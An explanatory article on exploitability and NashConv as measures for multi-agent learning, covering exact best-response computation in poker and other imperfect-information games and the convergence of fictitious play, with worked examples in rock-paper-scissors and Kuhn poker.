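# Exploitability, best responses and equilibrium solvers as baselines for multi-agent learning

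## What do best response and exploitability measure?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, programs learn by trial and error among other decision-makers, such as poker opponents, partners in a card game or rival bidders at an auction. When a program learns alone in a fixed environment, its average reward measures how well it has done. When it faces an opponent, its average reward also depends on how well the opponent plays, so a high score may mean only that the opponent was weak.

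Game theory offers a different test, which holds the learned behaviour fixed and finds the reply that earns the most against it. Game theorists call this reply a best response. The amount it wins, averaged over the seats of the game, is the exploitability of the learned behaviour. When two players have exactly opposed interests, an exploitability of zero means that no opponent can come out ahead in the long run.

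### Games, policies and information sets

The games considered here are modeled as trees. Play starts at the root. At each node, either a player picks an action or chance does, by dealing a card or rolling a die, and every branch ends in a payoff for each player. The sequence of actions leading to a node, including those taken by chance, is its history. Poker players, unlike chess players, don't know the full history because some cards are dealt face down. Players can act only on what they can see, so theorists group all the histories that look the same to the player whose turn it is into an information set. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh et al., 2011) explains that in poker, histories that differ only in the opponent's private cards belong to the same information set.

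A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each available action at every information set. These probabilities must be the same for all situations in an information set, so a poker policy cannot bet differently depending on whether the opponent's hidden hand is a pair of aces or a pair of twos.

Games with simultaneous moves fit the same scheme. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a widely used software library of games and solvers, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. The first player writes a choice on paper and lays it face down, and then the second player does the same. The second player moves later but can't see the first player's choice, so they face one information set containing three histories. Rock-paper-scissors is therefore a game of imperfect information, like poker, and it is small enough to work by hand.

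When the players' policies $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$ are fixed, every ending of the game has a definite probability. Player $i$'s expected value $u_i(\pi)$ is the average of that player's payoffs, weighted by these probabilities. A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss, so that $u_1 = -u_2$.

### The value of a game

Suppose player 1 has to announce a policy before play begins and player 2 may then choose any reply. Player 1 should announce the policy whose worst case is best. One might expect player 2 to do worse if the order of announcement were the other way round, but in a finite two-player zero-sum game the order makes no difference, provided that players may randomise:

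$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2) \;=\; \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2) \;=\; v^*$$

This common number $v^*$ is the minimax value, or simply the value, of the game for player 1, and player 2's value is $-v^*$. If each player's policy guarantees that player's value, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing policy alone. Minimax and Nash equilibrium policies coincide in two-player zero-sum games but can differ in other games.

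A game's value need not be zero. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) lists values for five mid-sized games in which a win counts 1 and a loss −1. Dark Hex on a 3×3 board, where each player tries to connect two opposite edges without seeing the other's stones, has a value of 1, so a first player who plays correctly always wins. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, which hides the opponent's marks, has a value of about 0.67, and a version of Liar's Dice has a value of only 0.018. A second player who loses every game of Dark Hex to a perfect first player has made no mistake, so any sensible measure of weakness has to subtract the loss that comes from the seat.

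### From shortfall to exploitability

Since most games give the two seats different roles, an agent needs a policy for each seat, and exploitability belongs to the pair. Take the seats one at a time. Player 1's shortfall is the gap between the value of the game and what $\pi_1$ earns against its best response:

$$d_1 = v^* - \min_{\pi_2'} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2')$$

For player 2 the value is $-v^*$, so

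$$d_2 = -v^* - \min_{\pi_1'} u_2(\pi_1',\pi_2)$$

Neither shortfall can be negative, because no policy has a worst case better than the value. As they stand, both formulas call for $v^*$, and finding $v^*$ is in general as hard as solving the game. But the game is zero-sum, so the least that player 1 can receive is minus the most that player 2 can take, and the same holds with the players exchanged. Substituting gives

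$$d_1 = v^* + \max_{\pi_2'} u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2'), \qquad d_2 = -v^* + \max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1',\pi_2)$$

and in the sum the value drops out:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = d_1 + d_2 = \max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1',\pi_2) + \max_{\pi_2'} u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2')$$

Computing NashConv requires only two best responses, one against each seat, but in a large game even one can take more computation than anyone has available. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the same derivation, but its last step as printed lacks a minus sign. Exploitability is NashConv divided by the number of players, here two. It equals the average amount a perfect opponent wins per game when the seats alternate.

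In Dark Hex, for example, the best response to an agent that plays both seats perfectly scores 1 as first player and −1 as second. The two scores cancel, so the agent's exploitability is zero, however large the advantage of moving first.

NashConv also has a second definition, which makes sense for games of any kind. Let $\delta_i$ be player $i$'s incentive to deviate, that is, how much $i$ would gain by switching to a best response while the others stay put:

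$$\delta_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi), \qquad \text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \delta_i(\pi)$$

Player $i$'s incentive to deviate is the most it could gain by changing its own policy while the other players' policies, $\pi_{-i}$, stay fixed. In a two-player zero-sum game, the payoffs $u_1(\pi)$ and $u_2(\pi)$ cancel, so the two incentives sum to $d_1 + d_2$, where the shortfall $d_i$ is how far player $i$'s payoff against a best-responding opponent falls below the value of the game. The individual terms can differ. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose player 1 always plays rock and player 2 plays each move with probability 1/3. The shortfalls are 1 and 0, because only player 1's policy can be exploited. The incentives to deviate are 0 and 1, because player 1 can gain nothing against a uniform opponent, while player 2 could gain a point by switching to paper. Readers who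 don't know which definition a per-player figure uses can easily attribute the flaw to the wrong player.

A player's incentive to deviate is never negative, so NashConv is zero only if every player's incentive is zero, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

### One name for three quantities

Papers define "exploitability" differently. Lanctot and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players, as does *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026). In the two-player case, *ApproxED* (2023) equates exploitability with the duality gap, which is the undivided sum. *StratFormer* (2026) defines it for a single policy, as that policy's loss relative to the value of the game, and then reports half of NashConv. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, avoid the ambiguity by reporting the sum as NashConv.

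The choice of measure changes published numbers by a factor of two. Leduc poker, a miniature poker game with 936 information sets, is a common test case. For the policy that chooses uniformly at random in this game, Timbers and colleagues report a NashConv of 4.74, while *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of fast game environments, gives an exploitability of 2.3736. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compared them without checking the measures would wrongly conclude that one random player was twice as good as the other.

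Poker researchers usually report results in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. A rule of thumb among professionals is that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/g. In heads-up (two-player) hold'em, a player who always folds loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, or 750 mbb/g on average, which is the exploitability that Johanson and colleagues list. *Approximate Exploitability* lists 1.50 for the same behaviour because it counts in whole big blinds and adds the two seats together. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a report on reproducing earlier results, had to convert such figures to a common measure before comparing them.

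From here on, exploitability means NashConv divided by the number of players, and a sum goes by the name NashConv.

### Rock-paper-scissors in numbers

Suppose a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and an agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$ as either player. An opponent who always plays rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so it earns $s - p$ on average. Always playing paper earns $r - s$, and always playing scissors earns $p - r$. Mixing these strategies cannot earn more than the best of them. The game is symmetric and its value is zero, so the agent's exploitability is the largest of the three numbers.

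For an agent that always plays rock, the largest of the three numbers is $r - s = 1$, the worst possible score in this game. For the policy (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the numbers are 0, 0.25 and −0.25. The best response is always to play paper, which wins an average of 0.25 points per game, so the exploitability is 0.25 (the NashConv is 0.5). Only the uniform policy makes all three numbers zero. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) note in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that it is the game's only equilibrium.

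Now let the same agents play matches. The table gives the average winnings of each agent per game.

| Agent | Against uniform | Against always scissors | Against always paper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every policy breaks even on average against the uniform policy, so a match against it cannot distinguish the three agents, however long it lasts. Against an opponent who favours scissors, the most exploitable agent wins the most and the equilibrium agent breaks even, so ranking the agents by winnings exactly reverses their ranking by exploitability. Only an opponent who plays paper exposes the weakness, and a tournament organiser who doesn't already know about it has no particular reason to include such an opponent.

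### Why a ranking is not enough

Win rates and ratings are relative measures. They describe how an agent does against whoever else took part. The best known is the Elo system, devised for chess, which gives each player $i$ a number $r_i$ and predicts that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

Elo gives each player a single rating, which forces the odds to multiply. If A is a 2:1 favourite over B, and B a 3:1 favourite over C, then A must be a 6:1 favourite over C. Real contests may not follow this rule. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, a 2023 paper on ranking methods, gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Under Elo, the first two rates imply that A beats C about 57% of the time, so no set of ratings fits all three.

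Elo ratings are even less reliable when results run in a circle. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, note that rock, paper and scissors all receive the same Elo rating. Elo therefore predicts an even contest for every pair, although paper always beats rock. The paper also describes a circle among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that used a value network beat a version that used a policy network in 70% of games. The policy-network version beat Zen, another Go program, in every game, and Zen beat the value-network version in 60% of games. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

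An agent's tournament results also depend on which other agents are entered. If two more copies of scissors join a rock-paper-scissors tournament, rock goes from winning one of its two pairings to winning three of four, and it moves into first place without having changed. Balduzzi and colleagues point out more generally that adding copies of an agent inflates the ratings of the agents that beat it. This is a problem for training methods that use ratings to decide which agents to keep.

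Ratings are nonetheless still in use. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Game Arena, where Google DeepMind and Kaggle rate 39 language models on an Elo scale across ten games. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, is rated 424, about 63 points above the next model, which gives it an expected score of about 59% against that model. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings assume a single transitive strength and hold only for the pool of models and games that produced them. Such ratings may be enough for deciding which of several available models plays better against the rest, but they do not show how any of them would fare against an opponent outside the pool.

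Exploitability is an absolute measure in the sense that no pool enters into it. Let an agent play $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ in the two seats, and let an arbitrary opponent play $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. With alternating seats the opponent's average winnings are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[u_1(\tau_1,\pi_2) + u_2(\pi_1,\tau_2)\big] \;\le\; \text{exploitability}(\pi)$$

because each term on the left is at most the corresponding maximum in the definition. The bound covers human experts, programs nobody has written yet, and an adversary who has read the policy line by line. If the exploitability is zero, no opponent does better than break even. The guarantee concerns average results, so an opponent may still win any given game, and it limits losses without promising any winnings from weak players.

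Head-to-head results and exploitability can differ widely even in small games. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent at Leduc poker with a standard reinforcement learning method and played it against a near-equilibrium policy. The agent lost by only 0.72 per game, but its exploitability is 2.39, slightly worse than that of the random player. The near-equilibrium policy won less than a third of what a best response would have won, because an equilibrium policy limits its own losses and does not target an opponent's particular mistakes.

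The 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition had the same problem at full scale. Johanson and colleagues obtained seven of its heads-up limit hold'em entrants and computed their exploitability exactly. Four of the programs had lost to Rockhopper, the top-ranked entrant, by between 1 and 9 mbb/g, so they looked about equally strong on those results. Their exploitabilities ranged from 135 to 399 mbb/g, and Rockhopper's was 300, more than twice that of two of the programs it had narrowly beaten.

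## How is an exact best response computed, and in how large a game?

NashConv takes one maximum per player, over every policy that player could adopt. A player with six information sets and two actions at each has 64 deterministic policies, and each further information set at least doubles that number. The maximum can be computed without listing them, because an opponent with a fixed policy acts as a source of chance with known probabilities, like dice or a deck of cards. The responder therefore faces a planning problem with no other decision-maker. A single pass over the game tree solves it exactly if the players have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they have seen or done.

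### The tree walk

The conventional algorithm, as Johanson and colleagues describe it, is a recursive walk:

1. Fix the opponent's policy and choose the responder's seat.
2. Go down the tree from the root, multiplying the probabilities of the actions that chance and the opponent take. The product at each point is its reach probability. The responder's own actions count as 1.
3. At each ending, multiply the responder's payoff by the reach probability, and add up the results over all the endings that the responder cannot tell apart.
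4. Come back up. Where chance or the opponent acts, add the values of the branches. Where the responder acts, compare the totals of the available actions over the whole information set and keep the largest.
5. The number that arrives at the root is the best response's average payoff.

Two details are easy to get wrong. Step 4 adds the branches at the opponent's nodes without weighting them, because the reach probabilities already include the weights. Step 2 can omit the responder's own probabilities because, under perfect recall, all histories in an information set contain the same actions by the responder. Including those probabilities would multiply every total by the same factor and leave the ranking of the actions unchanged.

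OpenSpiel's Python version, DeepMind's *best_response.py* (2019), first lists the states in each information set with their reach probabilities. It then picks the action with the highest total value, weighted by those probabilities, and stores each answer to avoid recomputing it. An optional threshold skips improbable branches, which makes the computation faster but less accurate.

### Kuhn poker by hand

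Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card face down. Player 1 either checks or bets one more chip. After a bet, player 2 can fold and lose one chip, or call. If player 2 calls, the higher card wins two chips. After a check, player 2 can also check or bet. If player 2 checks, the higher card wins one chip. If player 2 bets, player 1 has to fold or call.

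Suppose player 2 always bets after a check and always calls a bet. The six possible deals are equally likely and player 2's actions all have probability 1, so every reach probability is 1/6. For each card player 1 may hold, the table gives the sum of payoff times reach probability over the two cards player 2 may hold.

| Player 1's card | Bet | Check, then fold | Check, then call | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
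| King | +2/3 | −1/3 | +2/3 | +2/3 |
| Queen | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Jack | −2/3 | −1/3 | −2/3 | −1/3 |

The last column adds up to 1/3, so player 1's best response wins a third of a chip per hand. The value of the game is a loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand for player 1, under perfect play by both sides. Player 2's shortfall is therefore 1/3 + 1/18 = 7/18 of a chip per hand.

Taking the maximum at every state, instead of once per information set, gives too large a value. With the queen, player 1 does best to bet against a jack, winning two chips, and to check and then fold against a king, losing one. Choosing separately for each deal therefore makes the queen worth (2 − 1)/6 = 1/6 instead of 0 and raises the total to 1/2, which no player can earn without seeing the opponent's card. The values for the king and the jack are unaffected, because the best play with either is the same whatever player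 2 holds.

Reach probabilities matter more when the opponent mixes. Let player 2 now play an equilibrium policy. After a check, player 2 bets with the king, checks with the queen, and bluffs with the jack one time in three. Facing a bet, player 2 calls with the king, folds the jack, and calls with the queen one time in three. Suppose player 1 holds the queen, checks, and sees a bet. The bet comes from the king with reach probability 1/6 and from the jack with reach probability 1/18. Folding is worth −(1/6 + 1/18) = −2/9, and calling is worth 2/18 − 2/6 = −2/9, so the two actions are equally good for player 1.

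The complete walk against this policy gives 7/18 for the king, −2/18 for the queen and −6/18 for the jack, a total of −1/18, so player 1 cannot do better than −1/18 against it. If player 1 always checks, then answers a bet by calling with the king, folding the jack, and calling with the queen one time in three, player 2's best response wins exactly 1/18. Together, the two results prove that the value of the game to player 1 is −1/18.

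The number at the root is also the most a player can win, on average, from a particular opponent. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of poker agents that learn to profit from weak play, computes this maximum exactly for sets of simple Kuhn and Leduc opponents and reports an agent's winnings as a fraction of it. In Leduc, the maximum against an opponent that always folds is one big blind per hand, since the responder can bet every time and take the pot.

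### Limit hold'em in a day

The walk visits each state only once, but it is still far too slow for real poker. In heads-up limit hold'em, each player receives two private cards, five public cards appear in stages, and there are four rounds of betting with fixed bet sizes. Johanson and colleagues counted 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states in this game and estimated that a machine processing three billion states per second would need ten years. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) later gave 3.162 × 10¹⁷ states in which a player has a decision to make and 5.368 × 10¹⁷ endings, which together come close to the earlier figure.

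Johanson and colleagues cut the job to 76 days of processor time with four changes, none of which affects the answer.

Most of the speedup comes from reordering the work. The conventional walk takes the responder's hands one at a time and, for each, looks up how likely the opponent is to have come this far with every possible hand. These probabilities are the same each time, because the opponent cannot see the responder's hand. Johanson and colleagues therefore walk the public tree, whose nodes record only what both players know, that is, the bets and the cards on the table. They carry down a list of the opponent's reach probabilities, one for each opposing hand, and bring back a list of values, one for each of the responder's hands. Where the responder acts, they take the maximum separately for each entry in the list, which is still once per information set. There are 1,326 possible private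 hands, so one look-up can replace up to 1,326. Fewer look-ups matter because an opponent's policy can fill many gigabytes of disk, and reading it may take longer than the arithmetic. They estimate that this change alone made the computation about 110 times faster.

They also found a faster way to evaluate the endings. Once all five public cards are on the table, each player may hold any of 1,081 hands, and comparing them pair by pair takes over a million operations per ending. But a showdown depends only on which hand ranks higher, so the program can sort the hands by strength and go up the list from the weakest. It keeps two markers in the opponent's list, one where the hands stop being weaker than the responder's and one where they start being stronger. Moving to the next hand only shifts the markers. Because the two players cannot hold the same card, the program also subtracts, for each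 hand, the probability of the opposing hands that contain either of the responder's cards. It then adds back the probability of the hand that contains both, which it has subtracted twice. The result is identical to that of the pairwise method, and the evaluation runs 7.7 times faster.

Suits have no rank in poker, so many deals are identical except for which suit is which. A best-response computation can examine one deal from each group of equivalent deals and weight it by the group's size, which makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. This works only if the policy being tested plays equivalent hands the same way. A neural network that takes raw cards as input may not, in which case the computation has to cover the whole tree.

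Finally, separate branches of the public tree share no computations, so they can be computed in parallel. Seven betting sequences lead to the second round, and each can be followed by 1,755 essentially different sets of three public cards, which makes 12,285 subgames per seat and 24,570 in total. Each subgame takes about four and a half minutes, so 72 processors finish the whole evaluation in little more than a day.

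### What the measurements showed

Johanson and colleagues then measured more than three dozen policies, using ten processor-years of computation. The table gives their figures, in mbb/g, for seven programs entered in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition and, for comparison, two trivial players.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
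| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |
| Always call | | 1,163 |
| Always raise | | 3,698 |

Even the least exploitable of these programs could lose 135 mbb/g, more than two and a half times what a strong professional aims to win. Johanson and colleagues doubt that anyone could win that much without knowing the program's entire policy in advance.

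Low exploitability did not guarantee good tournament results, as Rockhopper's first place already suggests. PULPO is a clearer example, because its deterministic policy trades higher exploitability for better results against weak opponents. In 2010 it had the second-highest exploitability of the seven but won the competition's bankroll event, which rewards total winnings against the field.

Most entrants built their programs by abstraction: they grouped similar hands together, solved the resulting smaller game, and used the solution in the real one. Exact exploitability gave the first test of this practice at full scale. Johanson and colleagues found that finer abstractions produced less exploitable programs in all four families they tried, a result that earlier counterexamples in toy games had put in doubt. As the solver ran longer, exploitability kept falling in the abstract game, but in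 the real game it dropped quickly and then rose slowly, which they call a form of overfitting. Solving an altered game that gave the winner a 4% bonus lowered exploitability in the real game from 267 to 261 mbb/g, perhaps because the distortion masked some of the abstraction's errors.

*Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) addressed the overfitting by building best responses into the solver. One player stays within the abstraction, while the opponent plays the full game and, in all but the early rounds, uses an exact best response. On the abstraction behind the 2011 Hyperborean program, this lowered exploitability from 104 to 41 mbb/g, the lowest known for the game at the time. Other solvers have since brought it close to zero. In two smaller abstractions, the new policies lost by roughly 17 to 26 mbb/g to policies that an ordinary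 solver had produced from the same abstraction. The ordinary solver finds an equilibrium of the abstract game, which no policy within that game can beat. The new policies do worse against opponents within the abstraction because they are designed to guard against opponents outside it.

### Exact answers beyond poker

The fast method for showdowns relies on the structure of poker. For other games, researchers mostly had OpenSpiel's general routine, which they mostly used on very small games. Rudolph and colleagues list the games for which earlier papers on deep reinforcement learning had reported exact exploitability. The largest, with 24,576 information sets, is a version of Liar's Dice, in which players bid on both players' combined dice and may challenge each other's bids.

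Their own package, exp-a-spiel, handles five games with 6 to 27 million information sets. It stores policies in sequence form. Player 1's policy becomes a vector $x$ with one entry for each sequence of player 1's own actions, and the entry is the product of the probabilities along that sequence. Player 2's policy becomes a vector $y$ in the same way. A matrix $A$ holds player 1's payoffs, weighted by chance, for each pair of sequences, so that player 1's expected payoff is $x^\top A y$. Then

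$$\text{NashConv} = \max_{\hat x}\, \hat x^\top (A y) + \max_{\hat y}\, \hat y^\top (-A^\top x)$$

where $\hat x$ and $\hat y$ range over all the policies of the two players. The formula describes the tree walk in another notation. The product $Ay$ gives, for each of player 1's sequences, the total of payoff times reach probability over the endings that follow it. In the Kuhn example, the entry for "queen, bet" is (2 − 2)/6 = 0. What remains is to work backwards through player 1's information sets and take the largest total at each.

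Kim and Sandholm (2026) explain in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that sequence form usually saves work because each player's own decision problem tends to have fewer nodes than the full game tree. In the worst case, though, the time needed to multiply by the payoff matrix $A$ still grows with the size of the tree. In the five games of exp-a-spiel, sequence form is about a thousand times more compact than the tree, but $A$ would not fit in memory, so the program generates its entries as needed. For the board games, it divides the work among processor threads by the first two moves.

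| Game | States | Information sets | Time for exp-a-spiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 11 s |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 27 s |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 27 s |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 47 s |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 47 s |

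In the abrupt versions, a player who tries to move to an occupied cell loses the turn instead of trying again. The times come from a 24-core processor with 256 gigabytes of memory, and Rudolph and colleagues give 30 to 90 seconds as the usual range across machines. OpenSpiel's routine ran out of memory on all five games. The largest size of Liar's Dice it could finish in their comparison had two four-sided dice per player, and it took 527 seconds, compared with 0.45 seconds for exp-a-spiel.

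Computing an exact best response to a neural network's policy requires first converting that policy to a table. Holeček and Lisý query their trained network at every information set of the true game and rule out illegal moves. They then run the exact computation on the resulting policy, using OpenSpiel's routine for the smaller games and exp-a-spiel for Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. The result is exact for that table, and the only approximation left is the network's numerical rounding.

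### Where exact computation ends

Adding one side to each die in Liar's Dice multiplies the number of information sets by about 22. Two five-sided dice can show 15 different rolls if order doesn't matter. There are 20 possible bids, and each must be higher than the last, so every subset of the 20 is one possible bidding history. That gives 15 × 2²⁰, or 15.7 million, information sets. With six-sided dice there are 21 × 2²⁴, or 352 million. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, describe the five-sided version and 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex as the largest sizes of those games that they can measure exactly. (They give 52.4 million information sets for the dice game, a count that treats different orders of the dice as different rolls and includes finished games.) *NashPG* (2025) also uses exact measurement only up to the 3×3 board games,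 and for anything larger trains an opponent to attack the policy.

Graphics processors have so far done more to speed up these computations than to extend them to larger games. Kim and Sandholm made an equilibrium solver up to 18,889 times faster than OpenSpiel's Python version, but note that this does not necessarily enlarge the games it can solve. *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, September 2026) goes further, with a program that turns any two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall into flat arrays, without poker-specific knowledge. Both the solver and an exact best-response evaluator run on these arrays. But the arrays contain the whole tree, at about 570 bytes per node, so the 29 billion states of Abrupt Dark Hex would take up about 17 terabytes.

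Computing an exact best response in no-limit hold'em is infeasible. Players may bet any whole number of chips up to what they have left, and the version that the poker competition adopted in 2010 has 6.31 × 10¹⁶⁴ states by Johanson's count. The techniques that worked for limit hold'em help little here because they compress the cards, while the extra size comes from the bets. The public tree has to contain all of the roughly 10¹⁵¹ betting sequences.

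Exact exploitability figures for no-limit poker therefore come from smaller versions of the game or from endgames. Johanson proposed a two-round game with a 20-card deck and 3.26 × 10¹¹ states as a common test. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) measures exact exploitability in two endgames that begin at the last round of betting and allow two bet sizes. For the full game, Fan and Farina played a million hands against Slumbot, an established poker program, and won 33 ± 19 mbb per hand. This result gives a rough lower bound on Slumbot's exploitability but no upper bound on that of their own agent.

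Go is a perfect-information game, so each information set contains a single state and the trap with the queen cannot occur. But the game tree is too large to walk, since the 19×19 board allows about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. A program that always plays the same move in the same position makes the tree smaller, because only the responder's moves then branch. Even so, with roughly 250 moves to choose from, ten turns by the responder produce about 10²⁴ lines of play, and a game lasts far longer than ten turns.

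## How does fictitious play reach an equilibrium, and how fast?

A best response shows how far a policy is from equilibrium. In a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation, George W. Brown proposed that repeating this computation often enough would also lead to an equilibrium. In his procedure, fictitious play, which he published in 1951, two players play the same game repeatedly. In every round, each player plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past play, treating that average as a fixed policy.

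The simplest setting is a matrix game, in which each player chooses one action and the entry $A_{ij}$ is what the column player then pays the row player. Let $\bar x_t$ and $\bar y_t$ be the averages of the two players' actions over the first $t$ rounds. The first actions are arbitrary. After that,

$$i_{t+1} \in \arg\max_i\,(A\bar y_t)_i, \qquad j_{t+1} \in \arg\min_j\,(\bar x_t^\top A)_j$$

$$\bar x_{t+1} = \bar x_t + \tfrac{1}{t+1}\big(e_{i_{t+1}} - \bar x_t\big), \qquad \bar y_{t+1} = \bar y_t + \tfrac{1}{t+1}\big(e_{j_{t+1}} - \bar y_t\big)$$

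where $e_i$ stands for the policy that always plays action $i$. There is no learning rate to tune, and a player needs to remember only one running total per action: what that action would have earned against all the opponent's past moves. These totals are the action's scores in what follows.

### Robinson's theorem

Brown conjectured that the averages approach an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, and Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved it. At any time $t$ the two averages bracket the value $v$ of the game:

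$$\min_j\,(\bar x_t^\top A)_j \;\le\; v \;\le\; \max_i\,(A\bar y_t)_i$$

The distance between the two ends is the NashConv of the pair of averages, and the theorem is that it shrinks to zero. It does so from any starting point and however the players choose among equally good actions. It also makes no difference to the proof whether they move at the same moment or take turns, though Robinson noticed that taking turns seemed to converge faster in numerical examples. (The textbook version is not quite Brown's: Berger, in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that the 1951 paper updates the players' beliefs in a different order.)

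The proof is by induction on the size of the matrix. It tracks the gap in total scores, which is $t$ times NashConv, over blocks of $t^*$ rounds. If some action is never a best response during a block, the players are in effect playing a smaller game without it. The theorem holds for that game by induction, so for a large enough $t^*$ the gap grows by less than $\tfrac12\varepsilon t^*$ during the block. Otherwise, every action of both players is a best response at some moment of the block. Each player's scores must then be close together at the end of the block, and the gap is at most $4at^*$ regardless of what happened earlier, where $a$ is the largest payoff in absolute value. The gap at time $t$ is therefore at most about $4at^* + \tfrac12\varepsilon t$, so NashConv is below $\varepsilon$ once $t$ exceeds $8at^*/\varepsilon$.

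### Rock-paper-scissors, round by round

If both players follow the rule in rock-paper-scissors and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, they always choose the same action because the game is symmetric. The exploitability of their average strategy is then the top score divided by the number of rounds.

| Round | Action | Scores afterwards (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
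|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 0, 1, −1 | 1 |
| 2 | paper | −1, 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | paper | −2, 1, 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | paper | −3, 1, 2 | 2/4 |
| 5 | scissors | −2, 0, 2 | 2/5 |
| 6 | scissors | −1, −1, 2 | 2/6 |
| 7 | scissors | 0, −2, 2 | 2/7 |
| 8 | scissors | 1, −3, 2 | 2/8 |
| 9 | scissors | 2, −4, 2 | 2/9 |

After nine rounds the average policy is (1, 3, 5)/9, with exploitability 2/9. Exploitability doesn't fall steadily, and it rises in round 4. The player then chooses rock for seven rounds, paper for nine, and so on, with each run two rounds longer than the last.

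The runs lengthen because the action that will take over next has fallen further behind each time. After round 9, paper's score is −4 and rock's is 2. Paper gains only one point for each round of rock, so it needs seven rounds to take the lead. The top score hardly changes, because an action neither wins nor loses against itself. It rises only when the players repeat the leader for another round after the next action has tied it, which the tie-breaking order causes at two switches out of three.

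Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, shows that after exactly $t = 9k^2$ rounds the players have chosen rock $3k^2 - 2k$ times, paper $3k^2$ times and scissors $3k^2 + 2k$ times, and the top score is $2k$. With $k = 10$, that makes 900 rounds, counts of 280, 300 and 320, and an exploitability of 20/900, or about 0.022. In general, the exploitability after these values of $t$ is $2/(3\sqrt t)$, so playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts it tenfold, and bringing it down to 0.001 takes about 444,000 rounds.

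All of this applies to the players' average strategies. Repeating the action from round 900 forever would be as exploitable as always playing rock. An opponent who knew the rule and kept count of past actions could win every round. The averages approach equilibrium because both players follow the rule, but neither player's behaviour would be safe against an arbitrary adversary.

### Karlin's conjecture

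Robinson's theorem gives no convergence rate, but one can be derived from the induction in her proof. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) does this and shows that, for an $m \times n$ matrix, NashConv after $t$ rounds is at most a constant times $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. The bound shrinks as $t^{-1/4}$ for rock-paper-scissors and as $t^{-1/18}$ for a game with ten actions per player. At the second rate, halving the error would take 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds.

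Few people believed that fictitious play was so slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that its error falls as $t^{-1/2}$ in every game, as it does in the worked example. Simulations seemed to support the conjecture, and algorithms that minimise regret typically achieve the same rate.

Daskalakis and Pan refuted the conjecture as Karlin had stated it. Their game pays the row player one point if both players name the same number from 1 to $n$, and nothing otherwise. Ties are very common in this game, and the conjecture allowed the players to break them in any way. With three numbers, the construction starts when the row player has used all three equally often. The row player then repeats number 3 while the column player evens up its own counts. Next, both play only numbers 1 and 2, following a slow run of the two-number game, until the row player's counts are level again. Each repetition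 adds the whole gap of the two-number run to the total. The four-number game uses the three-number run in the same way, and so on, which gives a rate of $t^{-1/n}$. But the players have to break ties according to where they are in this plan, which players who were only trying to win would not do.

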